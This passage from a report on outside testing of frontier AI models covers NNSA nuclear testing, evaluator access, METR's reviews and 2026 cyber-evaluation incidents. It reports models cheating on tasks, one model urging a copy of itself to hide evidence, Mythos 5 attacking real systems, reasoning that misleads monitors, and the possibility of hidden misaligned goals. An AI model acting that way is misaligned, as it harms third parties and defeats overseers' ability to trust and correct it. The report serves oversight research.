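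Secrecy and the need for access are difficult to separate as explanations, because either would keep tests that use private code in-house. One way to distinguish them would be to ask a developer to give a trusted evaluator full access under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the developer refused, secrecy would be the more likely reason. If it agreed and the evaluator could run the tests well, then the tests had stayed in-house because outsiders lacked access, not because the in-house team had special skill.

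Another possibility is that developers invite outsiders mainly when a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Astra fits this pattern, since outsiders tested it in biology and cybersecurity but not in AI research, where OpenAI rated it below High. Mythos 5 does not fit, because Anthropic had METR test it despite considering it well below human engineers at AI research.

### When a rival ran the tests

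In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house alignment tests on the other's released models, with some of the safeguards around the models relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and cooperation with misuse. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for invented facts, scheming and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things.

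Each company found both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, which reduced false answers but also made the models less useful.

Unlike most other outside evaluators, a rival developer has the staff and computing power for large tests and doesn't need the other company's fees. Its private tests are also unlikely to have influenced the other company's training. But it profits if a competitor looks bad. When two companies test each other's models, each knows the other will publish its findings, which helps to restrain this bias but could also encourage them to go easy on each other.

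The exercise covered only models already on the market, so it could not affect the decision to release them. Extending it to unreleased models would be much harder because a developer would have to show its next product to a direct competitor, and secrecy would be a far bigger obstacle than it is with METR or UK AISI.

The exercise does not seem to have become routine. OpenAI did not mention it in its November 2025 account of external testing, and named no competing developer among the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have tested each other's models again without publishing the results, but unpublished tests would do little to reassure anyone else.

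## Nuclear and radiological testing with classified knowledge

Developers can pay a virologist to write questions and answers that test what a model knows about viruses, but they can't do the same for the most important knowledge about nuclear weapons, because US law keeps it secret. The US government therefore has to do part of this testing itself, through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons.

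### Information that is secret from the start

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, certain information about nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone produces it, even someone working alone from public sources, as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* Lawyers call such information "born secret". Restricted Data covers weapon design, while a separate category generally covers the use of the weapons, according to FAS's *Dept of Energy Wants to Reclassify Some Info as “Restricted Data”*.

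People who communicate or receive Restricted Data can face fines or prison if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, as it did in 1979 when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had based the article on interviews and public material. The government argued that explaining certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous, and the court temporarily blocked publication.

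Language models also combine scattered public facts, so Zhang and Henderson think a model's answer could well count as Restricted Data, even if the model never had access to a secret document. They add that an open-weight model's parameters might themselves be born secret if people can extract such information from them. The developer of a closed model can at least filter its outputs. Zhang and Henderson are arguing by analogy, and the ruling in the *Progressive* case does not bind other courts.

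Because of the law, a company's ordinary staff can't grade the most important test answers. A weapons designer may not write the correct answer into a rubric for them, and even marking the model's answer correct could reveal a secret by confirming it. Security clearances solve only part of the problem, because cleared employees still couldn't share the answers with uncleared colleagues or publish them in a system card.

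The law may also discourage companies from searching their own models for nuclear weapon designs. In the *Progressive* case, the judge appeared to infer from the danger of the information alone that the publisher had reason to expect harm. Zhang and Henderson argue that developers who have publicly warned about nuclear risks would be especially exposed to this reasoning. A company that ran such a search could end up with a collection of Restricted Data and a record of having known about it, so it is safer for the company if NNSA does the search.

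### How NNSA tests a model

Anthropic has described its work with NNSA in more detail than any other known example of such testing. The work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. NNSA went on to test later Claude models. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan* adds that the tests ran on the Department of Energy's existing top secret Amazon Web Services servers.

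NNSA's specialists question the model in a secure setting, trying to draw out dangerous information, and judge the answers against what they know. The setting protects the questions as well as the answers, since a well-aimed question can show what a weapons expert considers important. The specialists then decide what they can tell Anthropic, which receives conclusions and advice that people without clearance may read, but not the classified facts behind them.

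Anthropic can act on this feedback but can't check it. If a biologist reports that a model gave dangerous advice, the developer can show the transcript to a second biologist. But whether or not NNSA reports a problem, Anthropic has to trust that the specialists asked the right questions and tried hard enough to get answers. It also can't compare their elicitation with its own. Anthropic described the first year of red-teaming without giving any results, so the public can't tell whether any of the models gave a dangerous answer.

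### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that it had developed with NNSA and the Department of Energy's national laboratories. The classifier, an AI system that sorts content into categories, is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It is a safeguard and doesn't measure what the underlying model knows.

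NNSA used its red-teaming findings to write a list of warning signs, which it kept at a classification level it could share with Anthropic. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into the classifier. Anthropic then generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless, partly from examples NNSA had supplied. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic refined the classifier based on NNSA's checks and repeated the cycle.

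NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. Using artificial prompts allowed them to work together without disclosing either.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since the only errors were missed prompts, these figures imply that almost three quarters of the test prompts were worrying. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts. In a test of 300, about 220 would have been worrying and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11.

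Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a false-positive rate of zero. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 80. When real threats are rare, even a 1% rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 1 in 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, the classifier would correctly flag about 95 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000.

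The detection rate may also be lower in real use than in testing. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) says the artificial prompts were for both training and testing the classifier. Even if no prompt served both purposes, prompts based on the same list would resemble one another. A real attacker who disguised a request, or spread it over many conversations, would be harder to catch.

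Anthropic has reported on the classifier's later performance only in general terms. By the time of the announcement, it was running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. The classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic's next layer of review summarises several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that those conversations were harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging because they had not written their prompts with the classifier in mind, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts they sent or how many got through.

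Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but neither partner was ideally placed to judge this. NNSA could recognise a dangerous question but did not see ordinary users' conversations, while Anthropic could read the conversations but lacked the classified knowledge. A reviewer without that knowledge can easily recognise a discussion of the news as harmless, but would find it much harder to judge a technical question that only a weapons designer would see as dangerous.

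Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without such a filter, so the developer would need a reliable assessment of the model from NNSA before releasing the weights.

### What developers report

Anthropic has published less about nuclear capability in its system cards than about the classifier. Its November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 used a threshold called CBRN-4, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Anthropic defined this threshold in terms of a state's biological weapons programme and cited only biological evidence when summarising why the model fell below it. Anthropic admitted that restrictions on information had limited its understanding of the relevant attackers, so secrecy also hampers the assessment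 of state-level biological threats.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, uses a narrower name for the newer thresholds, "CB", for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic writes that external evaluators contribute to its decisions and that it describes their work in the relevant sections. The card has no section on nuclear weapons, so a reader can't tell whether NNSA tested these models.

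OpenAI once reported nuclear tests in some detail, for its 2024 reasoning model o1. A senior member of its national security team recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics. OpenAI screened them for relevant experience in industry and government, trained them on its risk thresholds, and let them question a version of the model without safety refusals. Some may have known classified facts, but they could not have used those facts to explain a judgement in a public document.

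OpenAI also ran two sets of multiple-choice questions. One had 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with a focus on preventing the spread of weapons, and the released version of o1 did 20% better on it than GPT-4o. The other had 87 questions that required expert knowledge and calculation. Any company can run tests like these, and they show whether a model is improving in the field. But a model that is just a good tutor for engineering students could also score highly, and the tests can't cover classified information, since staff without security clearances can mark them.

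OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models in the same three categories that OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra. None of these categories covers nuclear weapons, so there is no separate nuclear rating that findings from any nuclear testing OpenAI still does could change.

Under the CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, government nuclear experts could examine those companies' models without any result appearing in a model card. The agreements are not evidence that the experts have done so.

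### The laboratories and political trust

The US national laboratories hold much of the expertise for this testing, and they also use the models. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. It planned to install o1 or a related model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which would share it with the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. Some of the work concerns nuclear security, and OpenAI researchers with clearances were to review selected uses and advise on AI safety.

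This arrangement gives weapons scientists practical experience with the models, which would help them design tests. It is not an evaluation, because scientists using a model for research have no reason to look systematically for dangerous answers. Laboratories that come to rely on a company's models may also become less willing to criticise them.

The government is trying to speed up its own work. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment that it built with AWS for secret Restricted Data. An NNSA spokesperson called it the first cloud with agency-wide authorisation for this type of data, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. Brandon Williams, who heads NNSA, said the agency could no longer wait through procurement cycles of five to seven years. NNSA intends the cloud to support government research, but similar infrastructure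 could make it easier to test commercial models between releases that are only months apart.

The government's technical capacity doesn't help if it and the developer stop cooperating. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over AI safeguards, as O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. A week later, Salem (2026) wrote in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the order might affect the classifier project. CAISI later renegotiated its agreement with Anthropic, so some government testing of Claude continued. It is unclear whether NNSA continued its tests. If it stopped, Anthropic could not simply have hired a private firm to replace it.

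UK AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory may give it access to classified knowledge about weapons, but is not evidence that British specialists test models for nuclear risk. A British test would also need its own secrecy arrangements, and American officials could not assume they were free to share test answers with UK AISI.

### Whether secrecy hides weak testing

Developers can hire specialists to write better policies and recognise suspicious requests. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was recruiting analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological harm. According to Mediafax's *Anthropic caută un expert în arme pentru a opri „utilizarea abuzivă catastrofală”*, an earlier advertisement asked for at least five years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives and for knowledge of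 dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material. But former weapons designers are still bound by secrecy law after changing jobs, so a company that hires one can use their judgement but not all of their knowledge.

Because the tests draw on classified knowledge, a short nuclear section in a system card is poor evidence of neglect. NNSA may have cleared only a sentence for publication after months of testing, though a developer could publish the same sentence after a single afternoon of it. No independent laboratory can repeat the test, and readers can't see the questions, the number of attempts or the standard for a dangerous answer. NNSA's expertise in nuclear weapons also doesn't guarantee that it is good at drawing out what a model can do.

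Developers may also write little because they think the risk is small. Briefly notes that the basic science is 80 years old and that North Korea built a bomb without a chatbot. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information to show that the government needed stronger controls on plutonium. Zhang and Henderson suggest that policy may have to rely less on restricting information if models can reconstruct secrets. These examples weaken the case for treating limits on a model's knowledge as the main barrier to building a weapon. They don't settle how much a model could help, since North Korea had the resources of a state and Phillips never had to build his design.

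A developer could avoid some of the uncertainty by stating which version of the model NNSA tested, whether its safeguards were on, how long the work took and whether the company changed anything as a result. NNSA could confirm the statement, and neither should have to describe a weapon. Anthropic gave part of this information for its early tests, including the first model, the starting date and the safeguard that followed. Zhang and Henderson also want the government to publish clear thresholds and a process that smaller developers can use, because informal conversations with officials may work for only a few large companies.

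## What outside testers are given and how testing can fail

External evaluators usually reach a model over the internet, through an interface that the developer controls. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR broader access, equivalent to an employee's, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

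### Levels of access

| What outsiders get | A claim they can test | A claim still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A customer can get past the refusals | The underlying model lacks a dangerous skill |
| Early checkpoint | The model can do a dangerous task before it goes on sale | The released version will perform the same way |
| Helpful-only model | The model fails a task even when it doesn't refuse | Further training would not bring out the skill |
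| Chain of thought | A low score came from a refusal or a deliberate failure | The written reasoning gives the model's real reasons |
| Answers about training | The tests cover the dangerous subjects in the training data | The developer's answers are true and complete |

Refusals on the public interface can hide a model's abilities, and request caps can keep the sample too small. An early checkpoint lets evaluators find a problem before customers get the model, but it can go out of date during a long test. Charnock and colleagues recommend longer tests but warn that a model may change a lot over 20 business days.

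Evaluators given a helpful-only model still only send prompts and read answers, so they can miss rare results. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, evaluators who try 500 times have about a 61% chance of never seeing it. They would need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%.

Deeper access would help here. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and evaluators who can see these probabilities need fewer samples for an accurate estimate. If they can also fine-tune the model, they can check whether some training on specialist material brings out a hidden skill. Charnock and colleagues call this level of access grey-box. White-box access also lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal computations, which makes it easier to find a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. Charnock and colleagues wrote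 in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

OpenAI has let METR and Apollo Research read its models' chain of thought since GPT-5. Evaluators often have to take a developer's answers on trust. In 2025, for example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

A developer can answer an evaluator's question honestly and still be wrong. For example, developers try not to reward or punish what a model writes in its chain of thought, since doing so could teach the model to hide its reasoning. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that several faulty settings had caused some of its training runs to do this by accident. If an evaluator had asked about it beforehand, Anthropic's staff could have sincerely denied it.

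Developers have reasons to limit the access they give outside evaluators. Evaluators could use token probabilities to work out a model's size and design, and someone who tests for several companies may carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, issuing accounts that expire, and recording what evaluators do with the model.

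Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest includes checkpoints, helpful-only versions, the chain of thought and at least 20 business days for testing. SecureBio's four business days with GPT-6 Astra and Apollo's three days were far below that minimum. Charnock and colleagues say developers could provide the middle level, which adds grey-box access, today. But they had only public information about current practice, so they may have misjudged what some companies already provide.

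A developer can partly make up for a short testing period by giving evaluators deeper access, because they then need fewer samples. Extra documents help less, because evaluators in a hurry have no time to read them.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer safeguards), and access to the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also updated its answers to a questionnaire from METR's *Frontier Risk Report* and sent a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for outside tests.

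Such a guide can matter because scores on long tasks depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better in simulated cyberattacks when the harness preserved relevant context as sessions grew longer. An evaluator who didn't know this could easily underestimate the model.

METR set out to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. To find the time horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many lengths, scores its attempts and estimates how its chance of success falls as the tasks get longer.

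GPT-5.6 Sol cheated too often for METR to produce a reliable estimate, because the result depended on how METR scored the cheating attempts. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task doesn't allow. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness.

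| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of the three estimates a robust measurement. If cheating counts as failure, the estimate may be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. If cheating counts as success, the model gets credit for work it didn't do, and the result lies far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable measurements. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

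METR had the same problem with GPT-5.4, but the treatment of cheating changed that estimate by a factor of only about two, compared with more than 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks also affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator using slightly different instructions might have got different numbers.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but METR's own measurement did little to support it, and some of the evidence came from OpenAI itself.

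METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including a model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch and report these, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But a later model that seems better behaved may only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR considers it impossible to rule this out in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

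### The right to publish

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it. OpenAI published similar terms in November 2025, in excerpts from its agreements with assessors.

Assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may publish their work for non-commercial purposes if it reveals no confidential information without OpenAI's permission and OpenAI approves the text in writing beforehand. Confidential information includes anything an assessor creates or discovers with a model that is still unreleased on the planned publication date. Assessors can therefore say more after the release, but only about the version the public has. Results from a helpful-only version, which the public never gets, could remain confidential. In one of the excerpts, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then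 few people would still need to know what the model could do.

OpenAI pays outside assessors directly or subsidises their use of its models, and the payment never depends on the results. But OpenAI also chooses whom to invite next time, so assessors who hope for more work may still feel pressure to please it.

OpenAI defends the terms mainly on practical grounds. It says that confidentiality agreements let it give assessors information it would otherwise withhold, that its review protects this information and catches factual errors, and that payment helps sustain the organisations doing the assessments. It also points to reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that were published after such a review. These show that OpenAI approves some detailed reports, but not whether it has blocked others. The public would probably not hear of a blocked report, especially since the contract terms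 are confidential.

METR thinks it is very reasonable for a developer to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal secrets. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would cover confidentiality and not METR's conclusions about safety, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

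A developer's review of an evaluator's report for factual accuracy is harder to justify than its review for confidentiality. The developer can point to a sentence that reveals a secret, but it could call almost any disagreement about what a result means a factual correction. A better contract would let the developer remove specific secrets, require the report to mark each removal, and leave the evaluator to decide what the results mean.

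### Failures at outside testing partners

Outside tests can also harm uninvolved people. In 2026, models under test at Irregular and UK AISI acted against real systems on the internet. Both organisations were testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during exercises at Irregular, which had provided the test environment. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either.

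In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's upcoming investigation, Anthropic found a fourth case that its first search had missed. The case dated from January 2026 and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity.

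OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that its models had also reached the internet from a test environment run by Irregular, again because the environment was misconfigured, and had broken into a real website. Irregular had told OpenAI about the incident on 29 July. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular also ran the test environment in an incident that Meta disclosed. Problems at one supplier therefore affected three competing companies.

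UK AISI configured its test itself and deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could work under the same conditions as a human attacker. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of these runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual data traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

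The number of runs was similar for the two models, 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it can't explain the difference. But the runs were not independent, because some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. The figures are therefore a weak basis for estimating how often either model would behave like this.

### What the testers and developers admitted

UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admitted it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had no system designed to monitor the exercise in real time, and it had not told the models how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the model to treat the task as impossible to solve by permitted means.

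Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had spent months strengthening its internal security, but wrote that this work had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". For most evaluations, it had only run automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The company also changed its mind about the models. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they thought their targets were simulated. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points within the transcript, after adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the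 evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote.

External evaluators who rely on the chain of thought may be misled by it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Researchers could detect the problem only by changing the evidence and running the model again, which requires access to the model as well as the transcript.

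Anthropic's own audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests based on the incidents, including an exercise with no permitted solution. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These runs were simulated, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in a simulation, so it is unclear how they would behave against real systems.

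Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which had also examined OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. METR initially gets eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. UK AISI also plans to have METR review its incident. METR runs similar tests itself and reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties in its own evaluations (METR, 2026).

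### The halt and the new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began to review the transcripts. The in-house pause was brief, and the pause for external partners covered pre-release models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). By 31 August Anthropic had resumed in-house and external cyber evaluations. It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

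UK AISI's test began on 25 July, two days after the halt. Some of Anthropic's partners already had access to Mythos 5, so the pause on unreleased models may not have applied to it. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, after UK AISI had shut down its test. An immediate warning to every organisation that tested Claude might have led UK AISI to check its settings sooner. But OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, which was already a good reason for any evaluator to check theirs.

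Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, which it says it also follows itself:

- Tests run in an isolated environment without internet access by default, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation.
- The partner looks for weaknesses in the environment beforehand and confirms that the model can solve the task, because models given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to finish it.
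- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed. They tell the model that it should not use the internet, instead of claiming that it has no access.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, ends the run if the model goes beyond what is allowed, and alerts a person.

The rule about wording addresses a weakness in the Irregular tests. If a model is told it has no internet access but access is open by mistake, it may conclude that whatever it finds online is part of the exercise. An instruction to stay off the internet would still apply in that case.

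UK AISI is introducing tighter network controls and live monitoring, and its staff will have to justify internet access each time. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, and handles incidents. Irregular added safeguards to its environment and began work on a paper about running such tests securely.

These measures would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but they make it harder to test what a model could do in a real attack. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so an evaluation without internet access may underestimate the danger. Anthropic allows exceptions if it can work out with the evaluator how to detect and stop a model that goes too far. This condition is sensible, but it gives the developer more influence over how outsiders design their tests. Live monitoring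 also takes money and staff time, which UK AISI can spare more easily than a small nonprofit with a few days to test a model.

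## Outside review of a developer's own risk assessment

An outsider can also judge a developer's evidence and argument without rerunning the tests. This takes fewer people than a round of tests and carries no risk of a model escaping from a contractor's test environment. However, the reviewer mostly works with evidence the developer produced and selected.

### Reviewing an experiment that outsiders could not repeat

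The 2025 review of gpt-oss covered one experiment, in which OpenAI trained the model further to see whether an attacker could bring it to the High level in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiment because few had the infrastructure. That is a fair reason, since a weak attempt could have failed and given false reassurance.

OpenAI spent several weeks showing outside assessors its training method and records of the model's test attempts, and asked them for recommendations. It changed the final training procedure in response to some of these. In its research paper and system card, OpenAI listed the recommendations it adopted and gave its reasons for declining the others. In October 2025, METR, one of the assessors, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's response, so readers don't have to rely on the company's account alone.

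The reviewers could point out that a method was too weak and suggest a stronger one. But they depended on OpenAI to run it, and could not find out for themselves what a longer or different training run would have produced.

### How METR reviews a risk report

METR examines the whole argument in Anthropic's risk reports, from the test results to the conclusion that the risk is low. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the procedure in the most detail.

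On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the unredacted draft and showed which passages it planned to remove from the public version. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The team then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the argument depended on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and another was that METR had seen the model's full reasoning, not a summary.

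METR also wanted to know whether the answers in the checklist were true. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and to allow interviews with employees who had not yet seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not substantially contradict the checklist.

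METR made the review's most useful discovery by asking a follow-up question, without running a test. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The mistake affected how far anyone could trust monitoring that relied on the chain of thought.

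METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue makes a claim less certain but does not change the main conclusion, while a critical issue would probably overturn it. An early draft of the 2025 review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version contained 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of the final issues were new, so the two sides resolved more issues than the difference between these counts.

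METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions and found them reasonable. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were accurate, whether secrecy was worth the loss to the public, and whether the missing text affected any of its disagreements. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had given METR an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR had relied on this estimate but could not directly verify it.

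METR has since published four more reviews of this kind. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is the lightest of them. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers doubted the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Verdict | Anthropic's power over METR's text |
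|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Risk is low | Review before publication; no changes made |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Risk is very low but not negligible | Veto; METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Survey questions, internal review, some monitoring results | Risk is very low, but the report does not establish this | Veto; no redactions |
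| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Internal version of the report only | Risk is low, methodology in doubt | Veto; no redactions |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk was low, but models may have crossed a warning threshold | Redaction of non-public information |

METR accepted the main conclusion every time, which may look like a rubber stamp. The detailed objections give a different picture.

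### Doubts about the alignment tests

In both sabotage reviews, METR doubted that Anthropic's tests could rule out hidden misalignment. A model might learn during training to recognise a test or conceal a bad motive without reasoning about it in words, so monitoring its chain of thought would reveal nothing suspicious. METR considered this unlikely to cause serious harm with Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

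METR had more doubts about Opus 4.6, which was a more capable model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists several kinds of misbehaviour, some of which Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. This was probably over twice the rate of Opus 4.5, although METR had not compared the two rigorously. METR considered the misbehaviour only weak evidence that the model had misaligned goals, but argued that an assessment that misses small problems may also miss larger ones. It was therefore "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

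In a private answer, Anthropic told METR that its experiments on whether the model could secretly complete a harmful side task had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report stated. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, six days after receiving a draft of METR's review. METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. One significant issue was that Anthropic had mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, as a source of dangerous goals, although other stages of training could also produce them. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's usual training was unlikely to lead to such goals. But METR kept its two main objections,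 which concerned the alignment tests and the lack of evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic could not resolve these by rewriting the report, because doing so required new experiments that it could hardly have run in six days.

METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the first. This is sensible because a company could otherwise fix its report after private criticism and leave the public thinking it had been sound from the start.

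### The survey of sixteen employees

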